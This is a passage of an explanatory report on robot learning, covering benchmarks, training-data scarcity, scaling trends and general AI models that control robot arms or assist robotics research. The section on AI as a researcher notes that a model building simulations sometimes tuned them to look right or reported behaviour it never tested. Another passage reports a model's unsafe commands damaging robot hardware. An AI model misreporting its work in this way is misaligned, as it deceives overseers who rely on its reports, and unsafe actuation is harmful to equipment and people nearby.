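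Some robots already succeed 99 percent of the time, but on narrower tasks. Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 policy folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96 percent of the time, while Figure's robots succeeded with four towels 62 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because Figure's robots also had to put the towels in a basket, in homes that were new to them.

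DYNA's napkin-folding robot has the best published record for sustained work, with a 99.4 percent success rate over 24 hours. It folded 850 napkins in that time, or about one every 100 seconds. DYNA says this is 60 percent of human speed, which would mean a person needs a full minute to fold a napkin. That seems slow unless the fold is elaborate. A later version folds about 40 shirts an hour, in various fabrics and sizes. DYNA has also shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, so they do not depend on one familiar room. However, they work at a folding station, and the laundry is brought to them. A household robot would have to find the laundry itself, and none of these results shows a robot doing a whole chore in an unfamiliar home with 99 percent reliability.

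### Why results are hard to compare

Robots' success rates mean little without the list of tasks and the test conditions. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that humanoids fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's humanoids had a failure rate of 44 percent. The difference doesn't measure how much robots improved over the summer, because Figure tested only three chores and had trained its robots for each of them.

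Some of the conditions are hard to see in a video. Between attempts, somebody must reset the scene by unfolding the towels or scattering the toys again, and a tidy reset makes the next attempt easier. Figure gave every policy the same starting arrangements in its 30 homes, but many companies publish no such details. The Berkeley furniture robot's last plank had custom handles for the gripper. Companies also speed up their footage, up to tenfold in some videos of robots tidying bedrooms.

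Results also depend on how tasks are scored. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence reports average "task progress" of 72 percent alongside the 52 percent success rate. The model without robot training made 9 percent progress and completed no tasks. Measuring progress helps engineers see whether a policy is improving, but a customer still has to finish any task the robot leaves incomplete, such as washing a pan.

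Most published tests are also small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions, which can hide serious failures and inflate the results. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 14 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent. With so few trials, two robots would need very different scores before anyone could be confident that one was better.

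Policies can be sensitive to details that a person would barely notice, so more trials in the same spot would not solve the problem. Liao and colleagues varied three things: the object's position on the table, the table's height (by an inch or two) and the camera's viewpoint. These gave hundreds of combinations per task, and they ran 2,331 trials across three tasks. They then tested a method that picks the most informative combination to try next, which typically reduced the number of trials by 20 to 40 percent. That helps, but a real kitchen varies in far more than three ways.

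Simulated trials are cheap and repeatable, but a policy may score well by exploiting quirks of the simulator or memorizing its scenes. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid both problems. The company, which also develops robot policies, matched its simulated arms to real ones to within millimetres and kept the training scenes separate from the test scenes. Scores in the simulator had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on real robots, which is high enough to be useful but leaves about 30 percent of the variation in real performance unexplained.

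The benchmark has 44 tasks, which test memory, tool use and two-handed work as well as picking things up. X Square Robot tested four policies under the same rules, each with extra training on the benchmark's own demonstrations. The best succeeded in 53.9 percent of attempts under conditions like those in training, and in 34.3 percent under unfamiliar ones. This result fits Rivière and Denain's view of transfer.

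Another approach is to compare policies directly on real robots. RoboArena, a community project, has volunteers run two policies against each other and turns the outcomes into ratings like those of chess players. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a newsletter article, recommends such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials, and because tasks from many people are harder to train for in advance. But the tournaments depend on honest volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up to judge policies and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, which the article treats as gaming the benchmark. The ratings also only rank policies against each other, so even the best policy may be too unreliable to use.

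## How robots learn, and the shortage of training data

Most robots that fold laundry or tidy rooms learn from examples, so how quickly they improve depends on how many examples companies can collect and how much the robots learn from each one.

### Training and running a VLA

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical VLA called LingBot-VLA. It combines Qwen2.5-VL, a vision and language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a second network, called the action expert, that starts out untrained. Qwen2.5-VL can already pick out a cup in a picture and relate it to an instruction, but the action expert has to learn which movements the instruction requires.

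Those movements came from about 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine types of two-armed robot. Annotators cut the recordings into short actions, and another AI model wrote an instruction for each. Each training example pairs the instruction and the robot's sensor readings with the next 50 movement commands, called a chunk.

The training method is flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε to get sA + (1 − s)ε, where s is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives this mixture and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, by reducing the squared error of its prediction. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the policy starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it reaches a usable chunk. This helps when a task has several right answers. If half the demonstrators went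 round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learned the average would hit the obstacle, while one that starts from noise can go round either side.

*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a household robot whose policy runs on a single graphics card and produces a new chunk of actions ten times a second. A separate controller turns these chunks into motor commands 1,000 times a second, and the robot can keep moving while the policy computes the next chunk.

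Robots that learn by copying experts see few examples of recovering from a mistake, because experts rarely make them. A robot that drifts slightly off course can reach a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* measured the effect on folding clothes, where success rose from 34 percent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 percent with 120 hours, but was 82 percent with 160. The remedy is to let the robot try the task, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and use the corrections as new training data.

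### Predicting the scene first

A world-action model, or WAM, predicts how the scene will change and then uses the prediction to choose the robot's movements. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes one with three parts. An autoencoder compresses the camera images so that predictions are quick to compute. A visual planner uses the compressed images and the instruction to predict what the cameras will show over the next moments and, in less detail, later in the task. An inverse dynamics model then compares the present with the predicted future and outputs movements that would lead from one to the other.

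This division lets each part learn from recordings that are hard to use for training a VLA, which needs images, an instruction and the right movements together. The visual planner needs only images and a description, so it can learn from a video of someone pouring tea even though nobody recorded how the person's joints moved. The inverse dynamics model needs robot movements but no instruction, and it can learn from failed attempts, since a recording of a robot dropping a cup still shows which movements cause which changes. AgiBot trained the planner on 39,000 hours of video and the inverse dynamics model on 32,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained them together on up to 30,000 hours of complete demonstrations.

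Joining the parts creates a new problem, because the planner may predict that the robot will approach a cup from the left when the demonstrator approached from the right. The inverse dynamics model then learns to match the wrong movement to the picture. To address this, AgiBot generates several possible futures and trains on the one that best fits the recorded movement. In a small test of picking up a block, this raised successes from 3 to 10 in 25 trials. The finished model outperformed the others compared on two of three simulated benchmarks, but these results don't show whether WAMs gain more from each hour of data than VLAs do.

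### The 100,000-year data gap

Both kinds of policy still need recordings of robots in motion, which are scarce compared with text. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, calls the shortage a "100,000-year data gap," the difference between the time a person would need to read a language model's training data and the length of the largest robot recordings.

*The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) converts tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text, into hours of reading. It assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, or 23,400 tokens an hour. The 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2 would take about 85 million hours to read, or nearly 10,000 years without a break. A training set of 28 trillion tokens would take 1.2 billion hours, or about 137,000 years.

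Goldberg gives the same figure of 1.2 billion hours for Alibaba's Qwen in a podcast interview, A3's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025). He compares it with the 10,000 hours (a little over a year) of robot data that Physical Intelligence had collected, a ratio of 120,000 to 1. With Llama 2 instead of Qwen, the ratio would be about 8,500 to 1, so it depends a good deal on the choice of language model.

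Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, adds that collecting enough data to train a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at current rates. That estimate depends heavily on assuming no growth in collection rates, but robot datasets have been growing. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* puts Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, at about 2,000 hours. Three years later, AgiBot used 30,000 hours of complete demonstrations. If robot datasets kept growing fifteenfold every three years, they would reach 1.2 billion hours in about 12 years, though such growth is not guaranteed.

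An hour of handling objects is also probably not comparable to an hour of reading, because text is dense, while one frame of a robot video looks much like the next. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post on how the data gap might be closed, counts only one useful token per frame at ten frames a second, although an image normally takes up hundreds. At that rate, an hour of handling equals about an hour and a half of reading. The post then assumes that a robot produces useful data only about a tenth of the time, which reduces the figure to about nine minutes of reading.

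Counting raw sensory input gives a very different answer. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) cites estimates that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but consciously perceive only about ten bits a second. These figures differ by a factor of 100 million, and nobody knows where in that range the amount of information useful for learning to handle a cup falls.

Goldberg thinks that robots will need even more data than chatbots, because movement is more complicated than text. He may be right about training from scratch, but a VLA gets much of its knowledge of objects and language from its pretrained model. People also learn physical tasks from far less data. A ten-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 58,000 hours of experience, roughly twice AgiBot's 30,000, and can clear a table. Children have a sense of touch and brains that evolved for physical tasks,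 so robots may well need more hours than they do. Still, the example is a reason not to treat 1.2 billion hours as a requirement, even though the gap is good evidence that robot data is scarce.

### Four sources of data

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data, because the robot records its exact joint positions along with the video. But it is slow. Goldberg notes in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work gives only eight hours of data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about a billion dollars. That is about $114 per robot-hour if the robots never stop, or over $1,100 per useful hour if they are productive a tenth of the time. Larger fleets collect data faster, but each hour of data still needs a robot and usually an operator.

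Simulation is much cheaper per hour, and it works well for walking, flying and backflips. It is less reliable for manipulation, because the result depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. OpenAI's robot hand showed that varying the simulated conditions can partly overcome this problem. Companies can also mix in a few real examples. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* describes a project in which researchers used ten real demonstrations to produce 1,000 simulated ones, but expresses doubt that a hundredfold gain would continue indefinitely.

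Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people using their hands. But ordinary video is two-dimensional and doesn't record how hard someone grips a jar or exactly how their fingers move. He thinks researchers are unlikely to recover these motions accurately from video in the foreseeable future.

Researchers have made progress by recording first-person video of people and estimating the positions of their hands. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of such video. The error in predicting human movements fell by a nearly constant amount each time the data doubled, and performance on real robots improved too. *IronMind* (2026) found a similar steady decline in error between 250 and 10,000 hours. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) is a more useful test, because smaller prediction errors don't guarantee a better robot. It kept the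 robot data and the number of training steps fixed while increasing human video from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with every increase. Human video can therefore partly substitute for robot data, at least up to that amount, though the robots still needed demonstrations of their own.

The fourth source is robots already working for customers, who help pay for the data. Goldberg, a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, says its package-sorting robots collected 22 years of data, or about 190,000 hours, in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is over six times AgiBot's 30,000 hours, but it all comes from one narrow kind of work. Welding arms in car factories do even less varied work, and their owners save little of the data. General-purpose robots would produce more useful recordings, but companies can't put them to work until the robots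 have learned enough to be useful.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he expects general-purpose robots to soon enter a cycle in which data from working robots improves them, and the improvements lead to wider use. Whether he is right depends on how skilled a robot must be before someone will pay for it, and on how varied its first jobs are.

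Combining robot data with simulation and human video makes the data gap look much smaller. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts with an estimate that collecting 2 trillion useful tokens would take 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years with 1,000 robots. Cutting that by a factor of ten for simulation and another factor of ten for human video leaves 0.7 years. This assumes that simulation and video provide different information. If both leave out the same thing, such as the feel of contact, the second factor of ten adds much less than the calculation implies.

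### What more data has achieved

Experiments that increase the amount of training data and measure the result don't require converting the data into reading time. In one of the broadest, reported in *GE-Act 2.0*, AgiBot trained four versions of its model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of complete demonstrations, keeping the mix of data as similar as possible. Each version controlled real robots in 100 short tasks, such as closing a drawer, pouring and stacking, with ten trials per task. The models received no extra training for the test, and the rooms, lighting and objects were unfamiliar.

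The main robot's success rate rose from 17.1 to 22.6, 27.3 and finally 44.1 percent, and the number of tasks it completed at least once rose from 39 to 76. A second type of robot supplied less than 2 percent of the data, yet its success rate rose from 13.4 to 31.1 percent. Examples from one type of robot evidently helped another, as with π0.7's T-shirt folding.

The gains were uneven, and skills with more data generally had higher success rates. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between the amount of data and success was 0.80, though some of that may arise because easy skills are also easier to record. Wiping and sweeping involve similar movements, but the robot succeeded in 76.7 percent of wiping trials, with 824 hours of data, and only 3.3 percent of sweeping trials, with 65 hours. No version managed to work a zip, for which there were only 16 hours of data.

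The experiment's design makes the value of data hard to isolate. All four versions started from the same planner and inverse dynamics model, so even the "300-hour" version had benefited from tens of thousands of hours of earlier training. The experiment may therefore understate how much the data contributed in total. But AgiBot did not give each version the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

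Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with LingBot-VLA. They increased the teleoperation data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, gave each version the same further training on 25 tasks, and found that success kept rising without levelling off. The same trend appeared on three types of robot. But in their full test of 100 tasks on four types of robot, the best version succeeded in only about 17 percent of trials, even after 130 demonstrations of each task. The tasks had several steps, which partly explains why LingBot-VLA scored lower than AgiBot's model did on single skills.

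Robots can need far more training data for tasks that require more precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation on three tasks, including putting a square peg in a hole. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, ten times as many demonstrations cut the failure rate by a factor of about five, but with 4 millimetres the factor was only about 1.5.

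One proposed formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate is log N = m/(P − c) + n. Here P is the permitted error, c is a limit on the precision of the whole system, and m and n are constants fitted to the data. As P approaches c, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. For the peg, c was estimated at 2.35 millimetres, which is very loose by the standards of factory assembly. However, that estimate was inferred from a curve, and no clearances below 4 millimetres were tested. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations also lowered the limit. For delicate work, a better sensor may therefore help more than a much larger dataset.

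### The case for classical engineering

Engineers made robots precise long before robots learned from data. They wrote equations describing the arm and its surroundings and used them to calculate each movement. Goldberg argues that companies should combine these methods with learned ones so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data at work. An engineer can test and replace one faulty module in such a system, whereas faults in a single large network are hard to find. He says both Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorting machines use this combination. He accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail, and disagrees with its supporters mainly about how to reach that point.

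MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a 2025 conference debate among six roboticists about whether robots should learn from data or rely on models. Daniela Rus argued that no set of equations can capture a task such as folding laundry. Russ Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As its training data grew, it began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without models may work "until they suddenly don't", which is a serious objection where a mistake could injure someone. Animesh Garg favoured combining data with models.

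The experiments give some support to both sides. Robots' broad skills improve with more data, and nobody has found equations that describe a heap of laundry well. But the peg results suggest that collecting demonstrations is a poor way to make robots accurate to within a millimetre, especially in a factory where engineers can measure the parts. Classical methods could therefore speed up automation in orderly workplaces without speeding it up much in homes.

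### Computing power

Leading language models use far more computation in training than robot models do. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models typically used about 1 percent as much as leading AI models in other fields. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's language model Grok 4. Most of GR00T-N1.5's total came from earlier training on pictures and text. The largest robot-specific training effort used about 10²³ operations, or one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

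Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of data and limits on hardware hold robot models back, rather than a lack of computing power, because many of the best ones come from laboratories that also build much larger language models. If data became plentiful, these laboratories could quickly train much larger robot models on computers they already have. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, puts most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest language models have trillions. A larger robot model might be more capable, but it would have to respond quickly enough to control a moving arm.

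### How far the trend would have to go

Extrapolating from four AgiBot measurements can illustrate how much data a reliable robot might need. The calculation goes far beyond the range of the experiment, so it is not a forecast.

A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so statisticians often work with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. AgiBot's improvement from 17.1 to 44.1 percent raised the log-odds from −1.58 to −0.24. The data grew a hundredfold, so the gain was 0.67 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 44.1 to 90 percent (log-odds of 2.20) would take another 3.6 tenfold increases, for a total of about 130 million hours of data. Going from 44.1 to 99 percent would take 7.2 tenfold increases, for a total of about 480 billion hours.

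Other assumptions give very different totals. The table compares four and shows how long a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 robots would take to record enough data for 99 percent. Working 20 hours a day, the fleet would record 730 million hours a year.

| Assumed trend | Hours for 90% success | Hours for 99% success | Fleet time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds rise at the average rate from 300 to 30,000 hours | 130 million | 480 billion | About 660 years |
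| Log-odds rise at the faster rate from 5,000 to 30,000 hours | 11 million | 3.5 billion | About 5 years |
| Success rises in a straight line, by 13.5 percentage points per tenfold increase | 75 million | 350 million | About 6 months |
| Log-odds rise as they do between skills with less and more data | 540,000 | 9 million | About 5 days |

The most optimistic assumption is probably wrong. It comes from comparing different skills, where the log-odds of success rose by 1.94 for each tenfold difference in data. Within a single skill, the gain was often much smaller. For example, success at passing objects between hands rose from 34 to 70 percent as the data grew a hundredfold, a gain of only 0.76 in log-odds per tenfold increase. The straight line can't continue indefinitely either, since it would soon pass 100 percent, but four measurements are too few to rule out a nearly straight line up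 to 99 percent.

For 90 percent success, the choice of trend hardly matters once the fleet exists, because the robots would record enough data in about nine weeks even on the slowest trend. Building and placing them would take far longer. For 99 percent success, recording enough data could take anywhere from days to centuries, depending on the trend. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every published result and on the size of the fleet, and still disagree about whether data will delay reliable robots at all.

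The kind of data could matter more than the amount. Even with 30,000 hours of data, AgiBot's main robot never succeeded at 24 of the 100 tasks, so its average success rate could not pass 76 percent until it could do at least some of them. A fleet that spent a year sorting packages would record 730 million hours of data but might still be unable to work a zip.

A robot can also be useful before it is 99 percent reliable at everything. AgiBot measured what its model could do without extra training, while the household robot reached 84 percent at folding clothes with 120 hours of demonstrations of that task. If a job is common and similar everywhere, an employer can pay for demonstrations and corrections until the robot is good enough. This is far less practical for plumbing or home care, where every visit involves a slightly different problem.

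## General AI models that control robots and speed up robotics research

Work that varies from one visit to the next would be much easier to automate if robots could do it without demonstrations. General AI models, which also write code and answer questions, have begun to control robot arms on tasks they were never shown. They can also do part of a robotics researcher's job. If both abilities keep improving along with AI in general, robots may gain skills faster than we would expect from the supply of robot data.

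### Three ways to drive a robot

The most restrictive way for a general model to control a robot is to choose among ready-made skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that writes programs for machines, gives the example of SayCan, a 2022 system. SayCan scored each skill on a fixed list by how well the skill's description fitted the instruction, and weighted the score by the skill's estimated chance of success in the current situation. The robot then performed the skill with the highest weighted score. The robot could do nothing outside the list, and it was only as reliable as the skills on it.

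A general AI model can also control a robot by writing a program before the robot starts. In the 2023 paper Code as Policies, a language model wrote Python code that located objects, calculated positions and called movement functions. Such a program can react to what the cameras show, and engineers can inspect, correct and reuse it. But the model isn't involved once the program is running, so it can't change its approach if something unexpected happens.

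A model can also command each movement as the robot works, which makes it an agentic manipulation policy. It looks at camera images, moves the gripper, checks the result and decides what to do next. Ordinary control software still works out the joint angles, but the model decides where to grip an object and when to let go. The model can drop a plan that isn't working, but the robot has to wait while the model reasons. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model chooses a complete motion with several phases and reconsiders only before the next motion, so the robot waits less often.

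### Apple's AMP1 experiments

In November 2026, Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple tested agentic manipulation policies with AMP1, a software harness that connects a model to a robot. The model runs short pieces of Python code through AMP1 to fetch camera images, measure distances and move the gripper through a series of timed positions. The harness rejects movements that are too fast or out of reach, but it has no routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model must work these out in each attempt.

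The real-world test had twelve tasks with nine trials each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controlled the arm and succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials, with no demonstrations. FLUX 3 Action, a WAM, succeeded in 49, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA, in 30. The rules favoured AMP1 somewhat, because it could reset the arm and carry on if the arm hit something and its safety system stopped it, whereas the trial ended for the other two. Under the stricter rule, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, nearly twice as many as the WAM.

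The specialized policies did well on simple jobs. All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl nine times out of nine, and the WAM took 30 seconds while AMP1 took three minutes. The specialized policies did worse than AMP1 when the instruction needed interpreting or the robot couldn't grasp the object directly. One task was to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. In one trial, AMP1 slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

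The results were similar on *RoboLab* (2026), an NVIDIA benchmark whose main test, RoboLab-120, has 120 simulated tasks. AMP1 succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 49.2 percent for the best VLA on the public leaderboard and 42.9 percent for the best WAM. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 121 of Gemini's 173 failures to the benchmark itself, for example to objects that a two-finger gripper can't hold.

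When Apple kept the harness fixed and changed only the model, success on RoboLab-120 rose from 35.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.8 percent with Opus 5.5. This comparison matters more for a timeline than the real-world score because the robot improved with a newer general model, without Apple having to collect any robot data.

Practice also helped. *RoboDojo* (2026) is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. AMP1 with Opus 5.5 initially succeeded in 26.4 percent of attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues then gave the model a folder for notes and code and let it attempt each task up to 48 times, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. Success on new layouts rose to 84.1 percent, above the leaderboard's best score of 68.9 percent. The figure is slightly inflated, because they repeated the practice five times for each task and tested the folder from the most successful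 run. In simulation, failures also do no damage and the scene resets itself. But because the model itself never changed, one robot can pass on its experience to another by copying the folder. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 19.8 percent of attempts with its own notes and 42.7 percent with those of Opus 5.5.

AMP1 is too slow for most jobs. A successful real trial took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent 211 of them waiting for the model to reason. The WAM's successes took 44 seconds, though mostly on easier tasks. The real trials also used only one type of arm, with a two-finger gripper, and mostly involved small objects on a table. The model can't revise a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so it can't catch something that slips.

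### Other harnesses and harder tests

A model's score depends heavily on its harness. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 84.7 percent of attempts with AMP1 but only 25.3 percent with another harness, Astranomy, which has the model choose one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) improved a harness step by step with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sharper camera images alone raised success by 18 percentage points on a set of 20 tasks. The finished harness reached 83.3 percent on RoboLab-120 and succeeded in 15 of 20 real trials, so Apple's is not the only harness to score well. A low score may reflect a poor connection between model and robot, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

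General models do less well on harder tests. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. Each trial allowed 40 actions and gave partial credit for each completed stage. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4 percent on average. Models seldom finished a whole task, although five of them stacked bowls in at least 70 percent of trials. They usually identified the right next step, but they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

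The record score in this test doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend is based on a handful of models and can't continue for long, since a score of 48 percent can double only once more. In about two months, the lowest cost per completed stage also fell from $2.36 to $0.38, and the best rate rose from 12 stages an hour to 54. But the fastest model cost $4.51 per stage, and the cheapest took about four minutes per stage.

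Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, simulated 25 kinds of valuable physical work, including welding and laboratory chemistry. In one task, the robot must weld a bracket to a plate, and a scoring program checks the weld's size and soundness against an industry code. Every model failed all 25 test tasks, and the best model succeeded in 32 percent of attempts on an easier set. These failures suggest that skill at sorting objects on a table doesn't yet carry over to skilled trades. They don't measure how much of the economy robots can't yet automate, because Aggarwal and Welleck set out to create tasks that current models couldn't solve.

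### If robot skill rises with general AI

If general AI models keep getting better at controlling robots as they improve, the shortage of robot data will matter less. Companies already spend heavily on improving these models for other purposes, and robots would benefit too. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models got better at operating robots without any concerted effort to teach them.

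Isola (2026) adds in *Robot-Use Agents* that skills could spread across robots faster. Engineers usually have to adapt a policy to each type of robot, but a general model running in a data centre could control any connected machine after a software update. Existing robots might then improve whenever a new model came out, and the lag between automating cognitive work and automating physical work could shorten.

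General models might also help train faster policies. A slow controller that nearly always succeeds can record demonstrations without a teleoperator, and engineers can then train a specialized policy on those demonstrations. Aggarwal and Welleck did something similar in simulation. They used programs that could read the exact position of every object to produce demonstrations for π0.5, and its performance improved substantially.

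This hopeful inference may fail for tasks that can't wait for slow reasoning. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Claude plays robotics* that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A separate fast controller can handle balance, but steadying a patient who stumbles requires quick judgement as well as quick reflexes. Bagherieh and colleagues expect waiting times to shrink, partly because the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year, but lower costs don't necessarily make reasoning faster. If reasoning became ten times faster, AMP1's average successful attempt would take 90 seconds, and the arm would be moving for most of that time.

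Problems with touch and force are harder to fix with a better model. Policies that only copy people are bad at correcting their failed actions, but Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra eventually corrected 58 percent of its own. It corrected only about a third of its errors in aligning objects, though, and extra attempts didn't close the gap, because cameras often can't show whether a plug is a millimetre off. Models also misjudge force. In the trials by Leet and colleagues, one squeezed a pen lid and it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues also report that another team stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms after 33 trials because its unsafe commands had damaged the hardware.

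No one has shown that these controllers are reliable over long periods, either. They failed in 4 of 108 trials, or 3.7 percent, and with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 9 percent. At 280 seconds per task, a 3.7 percent rate means a failure about every two hours. DYNA's napkin-folding robot failed about five times in a whole day, while doing far more work.

General AI will therefore probably shorten the lag most for slow jobs with light objects, where mistakes do little harm and a robot can look, plan and try again. The experiments give much less reason to expect a shorter lag for work that is fast, forceful or dangerous to get wrong.

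### AI as a robotics researcher

Many robots learn by trial and error in simulation, which requires someone to write a reward function, code that scores the robot's behaviour. Berman and colleagues gave general models four hours to write reward functions and train policies for legged robots. Newer models did better, and some taught a simulated four-legged robot to stand, but none taught a humanoid to get up from the floor.

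AI can write the simulations too. Aggarwal and Welleck had Claude Opus 5.5 build all 25 of their simulations. One copy of the model wrote the code and four others looked for faults, such as liquids that behaved unrealistically, over three rounds of corrections. The checks were necessary because the model sometimes tuned a simulation until it looked right or reported behaviour it had never tested.

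Few studies have measured how much time AI saves. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) found that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Ilie and colleagues later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, and a researcher only connected the laptop and approved commands. The model was about 19 times faster than the Claude-assisted team on the four tasks that both teams had finished. Two small teams of beginners are a weak baseline, though, and experts would presumably have been faster.

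Those tasks were mostly computer work, such as connecting to the robot's sensors and writing code to detect the ball. Claude did worse at the physical part. It moved the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball home.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents control of up to eight robot stations to do research that depends on physical trials. People first helped the agents automate resetting the scene and checking the result. Each agent then ran trials, studied the recordings, changed the training code and borrowed ideas from the others. The resulting policies reached 99 percent success on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed per attempt.

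| Work | Slower arrangement | Faster arrangement | Speedup | What it mainly required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program a robot dog (four tasks) | People alone: 361 minutes | People with Claude: 181 minutes | 2 times | Computer work |
| Program a robot dog (four tasks) | People with Claude: 181 minutes | Claude Opus 4.7: under 10 minutes | 19 times | Computer work |
| Develop a policy that pushes a block into place | One agent and robot: about 5 hours | Eight agents and robots: about 2 hours | 2.5 times | Physical trials |
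| Develop a policy that inserts pins | One agent and robot: over 1.5 hours | Eight agents and robots: about 40 minutes | Over 2 times | Physical trials |

The last two rows measure the benefit of more agents and robots, not of replacing people with AI. Eight times as many robots made the work only two to three times faster, partly because the robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and studied each other's results. Faster AI would reduce that idle time, but it wouldn't shorten the physical trials. Simulation couldn't fully replace the real trials either. All three AI systems solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on real robots.

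Li and colleagues conclude that robot programs are becoming easy to write but remain hard to check. AI can't yet be trusted to do all the checking. In one test they cite, the best of thirteen AI judges scored 0.77 at telling from images whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that resetting a real scene takes a lot of work, hardware breaks, and some mistakes injure people.

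How much AI speeds up a robotics project depends on how much of the work happens on computers. If AI makes the computer steps twenty times faster, a project that used to spend half its time on them runs 1.9 times as fast, and one that spent 90 percent runs 6.9 times as fast. Better simulations can move more of the work onto computers, and more robots can run trials in parallel. Some forecasters expect a stronger effect, in which AI keeps improving its own methods of improving robots. But *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of such work, finds that no physical study has yet isolated a gain from that kind of feedback.

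AI's contribution to hardware design is even less certain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between designing a machine in simulation, building it, and having a system redesign its own body after physical tests. One of its examples develops designs and controllers together, but only in simulation. A simulated robot hand is easy to change, but a real one needs parts, assembly and months of use before anyone knows how durable it is.

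## Hands, touch, batteries and wear

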